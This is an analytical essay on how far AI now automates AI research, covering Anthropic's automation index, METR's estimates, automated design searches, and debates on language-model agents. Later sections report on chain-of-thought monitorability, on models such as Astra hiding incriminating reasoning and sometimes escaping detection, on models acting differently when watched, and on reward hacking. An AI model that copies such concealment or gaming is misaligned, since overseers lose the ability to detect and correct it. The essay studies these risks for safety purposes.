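Anthropic uses a measure called the R&D Automation Index to track how much of its AI research its model Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the index as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

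Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, they measure who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If the 26% that Claude leads took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

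METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

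METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Outsiders can't check this figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

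Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes other weaknesses in the comparison. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual speed-ups are not the same as a company-wide speed-up. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May, partly for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

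Published estimates of the speed-up rose quickly during the autumn. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September *system card* for Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, put it at 1.5 times or more. The later system card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic might have had a reason to exaggerate it instead, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

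Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in a share-sale filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The best available estimate for one company is therefore close to a doubling, but Anthropic's formal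 finding is partly a forecast.

OpenAI claimed more modestly in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene.

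### What a doubling implies about researchers

If progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument comes from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute has not been growing any faster, so better algorithms have to supply the whole increase in speed. If they used to account for a share *s* of progress, their own rate of improvement must have risen by a factor of

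*x* = 1 + 1/*s*.

*x* is 2.5 when *s* is two-thirds and 3 when *s* is a half. Both values fall within the range Cotra considers reasonable, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because some of the acceleration may have other causes.

Researchers also need chips for experiments. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, if labour and chips matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive for progress to be two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that labour has become about 10 times as productive, which she compares to researchers working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Her estimate is close to what the staff reported, although METR gave their answers little weight.

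By this calculation, making labour ten times as productive speeds up algorithms only about threefold when experiments need many chips. A researcher who works with small toy models and already has enough chips could get nearly the full tenfold benefit, and Byrnes expects the successor to come from research of that kind. If language models raised productivity as much in that research as in research on language models, they would speed up the search for their successor more than their own improvement.

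### Why the help may not carry over

It is much harder to say whether this does carry over. The Epoch-style index measures how well language models do on known tests, so it would show the same doubling whether Claude made the search for new paradigms ten times faster or didn't help at all.

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into two broad kinds. One is engineering, which includes writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. AI has become very good at parts of this. On a test that asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But the test doesn't measure whether AI can come up with research ideas, because the papers already contain them. METR found that AI mainly assisted people rather than contributing by itself. In McCandlish's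 summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

There is some evidence about scientific judgement too. Anthropic compared the next step that a model suggested during a research session with the step a person had chosen. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Anthropic still considered humans better at research taste, meaning choosing which problems matter and seeing when an approach has hit a dead end. The improvement is fast enough that this advantage may not last. But a researcher usually learns within hours or days whether the next step was a good one, and may have to wait years to find out whether a new paradigm is.

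Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to independent research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases is a small sample, and newer models have since surpassed both models tested. Still, the result fits Cunningham and Shetty's conjecture that agents are poor at finding distant designs.

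### Programs that search for new designs

Experiments in which programs search for new designs give more direct evidence of whether AI can find a new paradigm. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), by Liu, Nan and colleagues, describes a system of language-model agents that proposed network designs, wrote the code, trained the networks and studied the results. The agents looked for better forms of linear attention. In a standard transformer, each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so the work only doubles. Starting from an existing linear-attention design, the agents ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 designs that the researchers counted as improvements on the best earlier ones.

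The title compares this to the moment when DeepMind's AlphaGo played moves that no expert had expected. The comparison is generous, because the networks were very small by current standards and all still learned by predicting the next token. Most of the ideas in the best designs came from published papers or from the system's analysis of its own earlier runs. On Alexander's tree, all 106 designs would be twigs on a branch that split off after 2017. The low price is more impressive. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the whole search would have cost about $40,000, or about $23 per experiment. A small group could afford to run a search like this on brain-like algorithms if it knew what to look for.

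Language models can also find things that people have missed. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also sped up a basic calculation used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. The matrix result seems to be more than a rearrangement of what people had already written. But AlphaEvolve had an exact way to check its answers, and it contributed to AI by making the same kind of model faster to train.

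*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind, describes the search that moved furthest from language models, and that search did not use a language model. The researchers looked for a new learning rule, the procedure by which an agent changes itself after seeing the results of its actions. People normally write this rule by hand. Here, a separate neural network used data from many agents' play to determine how each one should adjust its behaviour and predictions. The researchers tuned this network so that agents trained this way earned more reward. They left some of the predictions without assigned meaning, so the system had to learn what was worth predicting.

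After training on 57 Atari games, the discovered rule outperformed every human-designed rule on them, including the one in MuZero, which Byrnes considers the closest existing match for brain-like AGI. It also did well on games that weren't used in the search. So automated search has already improved the sort of learning that Byrnes fears. The senior author was David Silver, the founder of Ineffable Intelligence. The researchers still made many of the choices, including the use of neural networks, the general form of the agent and the games that supplied the scores. And because the search didn't use a language model, the result is stronger evidence for automated research in general than for the claim that language models hasten the successor, though the boom may have helped by funding chips.

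An older experiment, *AutoML-Zero* (2020), gave the search even more freedom. Real, Liang and colleagues started with empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and used an evolutionary process to mutate the programs and keep the ones that learned best. The search eventually produced small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the method used in nearly all deep learning, and then added several refinements that people had also found useful. A program can thus discover a learning method from almost nothing, although this method was decades old and the tasks were simple image classification.

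### What a search needs in order to succeed

All of these systems could score a candidate within hours, and a slightly better candidate received a slightly better score. A search for a new paradigm may not have such a score. Suppose the successor depends on six ideas, and one in ten of the available versions of each idea is right. If each correct idea improves the score, a search that tries versions at random needs about 60 attempts. If the score improves only when all six are right at once, the search needs about a million. The 1,773 experiments on linear attention would have been plenty in the first case but would have had about a 0.2% chance of success in the second.

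Byrnes's view that a partly complete brain-like system would look unimpressive points towards the second case. If he is right, an automated search that rated candidates against language models would rate them all as failures until one was nearly complete. If his critics are right that each step is useful by itself, each step would raise a candidate's score somewhat, and the search could use those gains as a guide.

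However, a candidate can be measurable even if it is unimpressive. One commenter suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights. A program that learned to navigate a maze as quickly as a rat would lose to a chatbot on every commercial test, but a researcher looking for fast learning could score it easily. Someone would first have to decide that speed of learning in a maze was the right thing to reward, and people still seem to be better than AI systems at making that kind of choice. Language models could then do much of the remaining work.

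### Whether AI tools narrow what scientists study

AI tools may also change which ideas people look at. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics, and the researchers who did it engaged less with one another's work. This is probably because AI works best where data is plentiful, so scientists who use it gather around the same well-studied problems.

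Most of those papers used older kinds of AI to analyse data, and the study did not cover computer science, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots suggesting ideas to AI researchers. A narrowing of 4.6% is also small compared with a large increase in output. If AI tools tripled the work in a field while reducing its range by that amount, most of the unusual topics would still receive more attention than before.

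The effect could be stronger for language models, because so many researchers consult the same few systems. Suppose 1,000 people each ask for a promising alternative to the transformer, and the model gives 900 of them one of the same ten answers. Those ten ideas would get plenty of research, and perhaps a hundred people would be left to explore everything else. Similarly, the best designs from the search for linear attention repeatedly used a few familiar techniques. If the successor lies well outside the published literature, as Byrnes thinks, advice from a model trained on that literature could lead researchers away from the successor.

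### Who would direct the systems at the problem

The companies with the best AI researchers mostly want better language models. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Deep learning is broad enough to include some possible successors, but the phrase does not suggest a search outside it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which AI keeps making research more efficient while people still choose the direction of research, and that Anthropic believes it is on that path. If so, agents will look for a new paradigm only when the companies using them ask them to.

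An employer could easily ask AI agents to research unfashionable ideas. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform, according to Mint. If the company assigned 1% of them to such ideas, 300 agents would be working on them around the clock, compared with the 200 human researchers in the earlier example. An agent is not a full substitute for a researcher, and people would have to read what the agents produced. Still, a manager might let 300 agents try a speculative project even if they would never move 300 engineers to it.

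Researchers outside the leading labs could also find the successor. Silver's company and other neolabs are already looking for alternatives, and any independent researcher with a subscription can ask a language model for help. But outsiders lack the newest models. The Indian Express reports that the recent acceleration came from unreleased systems, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Staff credited the best of them with about twice the benefit they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Outsiders therefore get weaker help and get it later. They can also afford far fewer agents. If the people with the right ideas work outside the large labs, Anthropic's measurements overstate how much AI is helping them.

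### A research aid, or the researcher

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects language models to help the search for a new paradigm, but only in the way that PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), arXiv and Google have helped. He rejects the argument that language-model agents will discover any new paradigm, so that its arrival will be one more stage in a continuous process of AI improving AI. In a footnote he mentions a poll in which his followers on X rated language models a bigger help to programmers than code editors, although a substantial minority disagreed. He adds that he isn't sure he would care if his expectation were wrong, because other researchers are already working on the dangers of a world run by language models, and his subject is what comes after it.

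The comparison to a software library, made in June 2025, now seems to understate what language models contribute to engineering, since they lead a quarter of one company's research from general instructions. It may still be right for the conceptual part of the search, because language models have not yet found anything that amounts to a new paradigm.

Even a research aid could bring the successor forward by years. If the search has ten years left to run at its present speed, a tool that makes it 25% faster saves two years, and one that doubles the speed saves five. Byrnes's view that people will make the discovery is therefore compatible with the view that language models hasten it. Researchers who work with toy models write code and read papers like other researchers, so the tools could help them too. To rule out a speedup, Byrnes would need to show that the tools are of little use for this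 particular problem, and he doesn't try to.

One critic of his essay shared his doubt about language models but drew a different conclusion. The commenter argued that people expect AGI soon only because language models have been so successful. If those models can soon invent a better paradigm, they may bring about something more dangerous, but they would first have to surpass human researchers, perhaps by a lot. If they cannot, the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a better paradigm in the next five or ten years, and called this "a big sigh of relief". The commenter pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one.

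The other commenter replied with the argument from the falling price of a human lifetime's computation. The critic asked why one lifetime was the right measure when evolution had needed vastly more computation and drawn on far more data than one person ever sees. The other commenter agreed that both measures deserved some weight, but gave less to evolution because it is so inefficient, and put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if progress in language models stalled.

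The commenter's 20% estimate is closer to Byrnes's own forecast than the tone of the exchange suggests. Byrnes's forecast ranges from 5 to 25 years, which implies a 25% chance of a new paradigm within ten years if the probability is spread evenly. Byrnes and the commenter therefore roughly agree about how fast people would find the successor without much help from AI, while the critic thinks it would take longer. The longer it would take people, the more time AI systems could save by doing the research.

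If the critic is right, people will have very capable language models before they have the successor, and can use those models for safety research in the meantime. That period may be short, because an AI that can do original safety research can probably look for new paradigms too. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

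So far, safety work gets a small share of this capacity. In one week in July 2026, according to Mint, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of its computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for research driven by AI. If that 12% share stays the same until AI systems can find the successor, they will use about seven times as much computing power for capabilities and other work as for safety.

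## Whether the successor could grow out of language models

Developers could also turn language models into something more dangerous by changing one feature at a time, although this report has so far treated language models and their successor as separate technologies. They might train models more on results and less on human text, let more of the reasoning happen where nobody can read it, and let the weights keep changing after release. Most of the features they would be changing are ones that made language models look safe. If a paradigm is a shared learning method, such changes could add up to a new paradigm without anybody being able to say when it arrived.

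### Christiano's case for language-model agents

In 2023, Paul Christiano argued that building agents out of language models is an unusually safe way to reach a given level of capability. He had in mind agents like AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue a goal by breaking it into smaller tasks and writing out each step. He worried about the alternative of *end-to-end training*, which optimises a whole system on its final results and leaves the intermediate steps in whatever form works best.

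People can understand those steps, so they can see what the system is doing and intervene at many points. The design also gets more ability out of a weaker model. If a company could reach the same level of ability with either one huge model or a smaller one that works through fifty written steps, Christiano would expect the smaller one to be less likely to hide bad motives, because he linked that risk to the complexity of whatever developers train end to end.

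His other reason was that such agents do not need a crude, measurable goal. A system trained to maximise recorded sales might learn to falsify the records, an example of *reward hacking*. An agent like AutoGPT instead chooses each step by predicting what a person would do or approve of. Christiano thought such agents might become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

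He was less sure that anyone should try to speed up progress on agents. Better agents would attract investment to AI in general and leave less time to respond to its risks. His tentative guess that faster progress was good overall also relied on an argument about overhang.

### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that developers would not keep to this design. He pointed out that AutoGPT did not work and that training on human feedback already rewarded short answers, which pushed planning inside the model. He expected companies to train agents on complicated, game-like environments to teach them long-term planning. The results would still be language-model agents, but people could no longer follow their steps. He called this "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone hoping to align it.

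Christiano answered that models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, and that they had learned to do this almost entirely by copying people. He offered to bet that the gaps between instant answers, written reasoning and tool use would widen. He thought end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to performance, and that even models trained that way would still use steps that at least looked comprehensible. He conceded that, for questions of any fixed difficulty, written reasoning would become a less faithful record of a model's thinking as models improved, since a stronger model could answer them without writing anything down.

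Habryka also said he knew of no convincing case where splitting a task among several calls to a model worked better than a good prompt. Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, whose developers had tested the parts of its scaffold separately and found they mattered. Habryka accepted the example but guessed that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would mostly use reinforcement learning, and the scaffold would then contribute little.

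Christiano favoured a form of reinforcement learning in which an overseer scores each action, perhaps after reading a justification or hearing a debate, and the score ignores what happens when the agent carries the action out. He thought this would be roughly as safe as imitation and more competitive, but he saw a good chance that companies would also have to train on outcomes to keep up.

### Where an agent's goals come from

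Another researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, made a related distinction in 2023. An agent might get its goals from a scaffold, which states them in words, or from *fine-tuning*, further training that adjusts the model's weights so that it succeeds at particular tasks. It could also get them by imitating a goal-directed person in its training text, but he thought this mattered less.

A company could, for example, use a scaffold to tell a model to find the cheapest reliable supplier. Anyone could read or change that instruction and the plans that follow from it. If the company instead rewarded the model whenever purchasing costs fell, the model might come to value low costs, the appearance of low costs, or something else correlated with the reward. That goal would be in the weights, and reading the prompt would not reveal it.

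Most real agents combine scaffolding with fine-tuning. Cotton-Barratt warned that if an agent's underlying goals come from fine-tuning, it may have a reason to misrepresent itself in the plans it writes for the scaffold. He therefore suggested fine-tuning models to answer limited questions truthfully and helpfully, but not to be effective at getting things done in the world.

Cotton-Barratt knew that this might not last. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods using more computation keep overtaking methods that rely on built-in human knowledge, and hand-designed scaffolds could be overtaken too. Cotton-Barratt hoped that companies would use the extra computation to search among readable scaffolds, or would accept some loss of efficiency for transparency. He listed successor paradigms as a separate danger, partly because he thought only language-model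 agents were readable by design.

### What followed

During this debate, OpenAI was already finding that it could scale up a different kind of training. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the first convincing results on training reasoning models to mid-2023. These models reached the public in 2024, and training on verifiable rewards became standard. This training scores only results, so it is closer to what Habryka predicted than to what Christiano or Cotton-Barratt recommended. The complaints about cheating that Byrnes cited in 2025 suggest that reward hacking also arrived earlier than Christiano had hoped.

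Christiano was right that the reasoning would stay readable, at least for a while. Before they answer, reasoning models write notes in ordinary language, called a *chain of thought*. Researchers use *monitorability* to mean how reliably an observer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

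In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations described readable chains of thought as a safety opportunity that might not last. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), said that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour but deserved investment, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect monitorability. In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that "we got lucky". Transformers have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks because of how they work, and at the time they were bad at leaving things out of it even when told to. He warned that the written reasoning could drift away from plain English, that training might distort it directly or indirectly, or that new designs might move reasoning out of text altogether.

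Readable reasoning has been useful in practice. OpenAI said in 2025 that such reasoning had helped to catch misbehaviour in a model during training (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said it was also one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

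As late as March 2026, the evidence supported Christiano's view. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told more than 13 leading models to follow a rule in their chains of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. Most models followed the rule less than 10% of the time. Training on verifiable rewards reduced this ability, called *controllability*, more than tenfold. Low controllability is good for monitoring because it suggests that a model cannot easily disguise its reasoning. A February paper, *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, likewise treats readable reasoning as something that training on verifiable rewards can produce by itself.

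Six months later, OpenAI's newer models followed such instructions more often. In OpenAI's tests on chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes escape detection under adversarial testing.

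The same document calls Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks taken from the company's own work, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both findings may be true, since a model can behave better and also be harder to read. But the findings are not independent. OpenAI had warned earlier in the year that tests could overestimate how safe models were if the models learned to obscure their reasoning when they knew someone was watching.

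OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looked for the causes. Models that were better at predicting text could do more reasoning without writing it down, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The March result for reinforcement learning was the opposite, so its effect probably depends on the details of the training. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their notes were no better at evading monitors. Still, the study concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

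Habryka's forecast therefore looks better in late 2026 than it did a year earlier, though Astra still writes out its reasoning on hard problems.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Part of the change in Astra comes from its architecture. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once and then outputs a token. A *looped transformer*, or recurrent-depth transformer, sends the output of some layers back through the same layers before outputting a token. This process is called *latent reasoning*, or informally "neuralese", because it consists of numbers inside the network that people cannot read.

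A rough calculation shows why loops matter. Suppose a problem needs *S* steps that must happen one after another, and each pass through a layer can perform one of them. A model with *L* layers, each used *r* times per token, then has to write at least

*S* ÷ (*L* × *r*)

tokens to solve it. If the problem needs 12,800 steps, a model with 100 layers has to write 128 tokens. With two loops it needs only 64, and with 64 loops only two, which is too little for anyone to follow the reasoning. Nothing in the formula marks a point where a language model becomes something else.

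Astra is near the start of that range. Pachocki said the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", meaning it can do at most about twice as many steps in a row as GPT-4 before it writes a token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks the alarm is overblown because looping just reuses layers. The small model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, which has roughly the effect of giving it 44. A company could get similar depth by building an ordinary network with more layers.

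However, looping could make later increases much easier. An ordinary model's depth is fixed when developers train it, and a deeper one costs more to train. Developers could train a looped model with few loops and then run it with many. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses an experimental model, Huginn, that could use 64 loops effectively although it had rarely used that many in training. It is unclear whether so many loops would be practical in a large commercial model.

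Even with its modest depth, Astra is unusually good at reasoning silently. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next-best model. If that model solved half the tasks this way, Astra would solve about 90%. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the loops, since better models tend to need less written reasoning anyway.

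Companies have commercial reasons to go further. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding some of the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train cheap copies on a model's output. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had earlier found that a smaller model writing a long chain of thought could sometimes match a more powerful one writing a short chain. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

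### Models that keep learning

Today's language models mostly learn before release. An agent can improve at a job by keeping notes, which anyone can read, but its weights stay the same. *Continual learning*, the method that Safe Superintelligence is rumoured to use, would instead store what the agent learns in its weights.

Such a model could become much more useful, since it would no longer have to reread its notes at the start of each session. It would also lose a safety feature of current models, which is that customers use the same weights the company tested before release. If 10,000 customers each had a copy that learned from its own work, there would soon be 10,000 different models, none identical to the one that passed the tests. A copy might pick up a bad habit from one customer's records, and no written note would show where the habit came from.

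This would bring language models closer to Byrnes's brain-like AGI, whose motives could also change as it learned. But unlike that AGI, a language model that keeps learning would still start from imitating people. This starting point may matter less as the model learns more from results after its first training, but nobody knows how quickly it would stop mattering.

### How this changes the timing

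If the dangerous form grows out of language models, their success hastens it directly. The same companies would build it, using revenue from chatbots and much of the same code. Crowding out does little to slow it, because a researcher who leaves another field to work on language models may be working on the successor.

In the simple model of research effort, a tenfold larger field added nothing to the search for a successor if the share working on it fell from 20% to 2%. If improving language models is the route to the successor, there is no reason for the share to fall, and effort rises tenfold even before any help from AI. AI would also help most on this route, because it needs no discovery far from existing work. Chips used for language models would also suit the successor.

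The choice of baseline matters less here too. If language models had never worked, nobody could have turned them into the successor, so this particular danger would not have arisen. If they had arrived three years later, the danger would probably have come later too, though perhaps by less than three years, because chips would have been better by then.

An additional lab has a more mixed effect, because it adds people and competition but can also choose which features to develop. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster formerly at OpenAI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

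OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, around the start of October. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They dispute this, and Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. In an open letter quoted by Understanding AI, they asked OpenAI and other leading companies not to reduce monitorability further while still relying on it for safety. A company that refused to reduce monitorability further could delay the dangerous form while continuing to sell language models, provided its competitors also refused.

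### Whether gradual change is safer

People can watch gradual change happen, which is an advantage over a sudden discovery. Byrnes estimates that brain-like AGI would give at most two years' warning. By contrast, researchers named the threats to readable reasoning more than a year before Astra, and OpenAI published figures showing the decline. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has also proposed a measure of how much reasoning a system can do without putting it into words. Developers could calculate it from the planned design before training begins, so companies could agree on a limit. The measure would miss some effects of later training, and Redwood recommends using it alongside tests of monitorability.

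Much existing safety work would also remain relevant. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that relying on chain-of-thought monitoring requires advanced AI to "keep looking like LLMs", but suggests that another model might translate less readable reasoning into text. Other safety methods don't need readable reasoning. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and places several barriers around them. Those precautions would work in much the same way for a looped model or one that keeps learning, whereas researchers preparing for a brain-like AGI have no such system to practise on.

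The warnings are less reassuring given how quickly they came and how companies responded. The steep rise in controllability took only three models. OpenAI knew that Astra was harder to monitor but released it anyway, having judged that better alignment and additional monitoring made up for the loss.

Companies can also weaken a safety feature without meaning to. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised some models during training for what they wrote in their chains of thought, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. The company investigated and concluded that the mistake probably did little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly convincing and estimated that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

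AI companies do sometimes hold back. By November 2026, OpenAI had paused some internal training and was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards. OpenAI could make these decisions because it had tested the model and understood what it had built. Such decisions will become harder if models learn to control what tests reveal.

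## Whether a later successor is a safer one

A delay makes the successor safer only if people use the time to prepare for it. How suddenly the successor arrives also matters, because researchers can't test it until it exists. Before then, they have to rely on theory and on other systems that may not resemble it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that language models delay a successor's discovery by three years but cut the time from discovery to danger from three years to one. The danger then arrives one year later, but people have two fewer years to work on the successor itself. If each of those years is worth two years of preparation before discovery, the loss is equivalent to four years of preparation, which outweighs the three years gained from the delay.

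In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his model, the risk of catastrophe falls as safety research advances. The longest delays make sense when that research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little.

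A safer launch may still not be worth waiting for, depending on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could raise that average to 1,400 years, launching it immediately would increase their expected remaining years as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. He notes that someone who also counts future generations could justify very long delays.

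For many parameter values in his model, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would spend the pause studying the system they were about to launch. Byrnes doubts that they could pause for long, as he expects at most two years between a new paradigm's first impressive results and superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy and a group far enough ahead to use its lead for testing. He thinks this might add months, but not years.

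### Christiano's overhang argument

Christiano argued in 2023 that faster progress on language-model agents might slow later progress. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for performance, a little more money could suddenly produce large improvements. Working on agents early would bring some of those improvements sooner, leaving less room for a sudden jump later.

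He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day now, slower progress later would offset half a day of that, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought that an extra day once AI was very powerful would probably be worth at least twice as much as a day in 2023. By then, researchers would have real failures to study in the laboratory, and governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do.

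If *g* is the number of days given back and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a present one, the net value of speeding up by one day is

−1 + *g* × *v*.

With Christiano's central guesses, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the trade breaks even. If no time comes back, the result is −1, a full day lost. If 0.9 days come back, it is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8. The trade is worthwhile when *g* × *v* is greater than 1.

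| Days given back | A later day is worth 1 | A later day is worth 2 | A later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The last column is relevant because Christiano expected the value of time for policy work to double several more times. But no value of *v* helps if *g* is zero, and nobody has measured *g*.

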